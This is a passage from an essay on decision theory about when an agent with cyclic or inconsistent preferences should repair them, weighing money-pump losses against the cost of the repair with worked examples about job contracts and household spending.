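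The traveller who prefers Paris when it is certain and Rome in the raffle could try the same thing. Perhaps she would be bitterly disappointed to give up a sure weekend in Paris and get nothing, but not very disappointed to lose a raffle. If she counts that disappointment as part of the outcome, her choices no longer violate independence. Someone who told her to be consistent might have talked her out of a preference that protected her from real unhappiness.

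To stop agents from splitting options whenever it suits them, Gustafsson treats two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. People can still disagree a lot about which differences those are, and an agent repairing its own preferences has to judge this for itself. It can test its judgement by asking whether it would have mentioned the consideration before anyone pointed out the cycle.

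### Repairing only what is expensive

Given these costs, an agent has little reason to aim for complete consistency. It can repair an inconsistency when the repair would prevent losses larger than its cost. Suppose the candidate expects to lose $10 a year to random job offers for thirty years. A repair saves $300, ignoring interest, so if their time is worth $20 an hour, they can spend up to fifteen hours deciding how much rank is worth to them. An arbitrageur could have taken at most $77 from the household over two years, so by the same reasoning the household has less than two hours a year to spend on a repair, which is little time to change how a family shops.

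A record of past purchases can help to find the expensive inconsistencies, and a measure like the money pump index gives more weight to a costly cycle than a simple count of violations does. But past losses don't reveal cycles that nobody has exploited yet, so the amount the agent would pay for each swap is a better warning. Someone with cyclic preferences over cups of coffee can't lose more than a few cents each time around the cycle. A candidate who would pay up to $100 for each change of contract could lose $300 each time, even if the only dean they have met so far charged $20. It therefore makes sense for the agent to examine its preferences over jobs, houses and pensions before those over groceries.

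Changing one preference to break a cycle can create another cycle. Suppose the candidate also prefers contract C to a post D at a small college, and prefers D to A. If they break the original cycle by deciding that they prefer A to C, they now prefer A to C, C to D, and D to A, which is another cycle. They then have to change a second preference, and with a large set of options they may have to change many more. Scoring the few jobs they might realistically hold avoids this, and is much less work than scoring every option.

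The agent can also put off repairing inconsistent preferences until it is necessary. When the candidate first notices that they might move between all three contracts, they can compare the three together, choose one, and write down the reason, so that they don't have to decide again when the dean, or a recruiter who has never heard of the dean, calls with the next offer. They haven't checked the rest of their preferences, and Gustafsson would still call them irrational if a cycle remained anywhere, though it would have to be among things they rarely trade.

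Small losses are a cheap way to discover which preferences need fixing. Chu and Chu's subjects became more consistent after a few rounds of trading modest gambles. A person who suspects their preferences are unreliable could look for similar low-stakes lessons, for example by making imaginary share trades before investing their savings. They would need to check what they had learned, since the bidders who reacted to a run of bad luck learned only to bid less.
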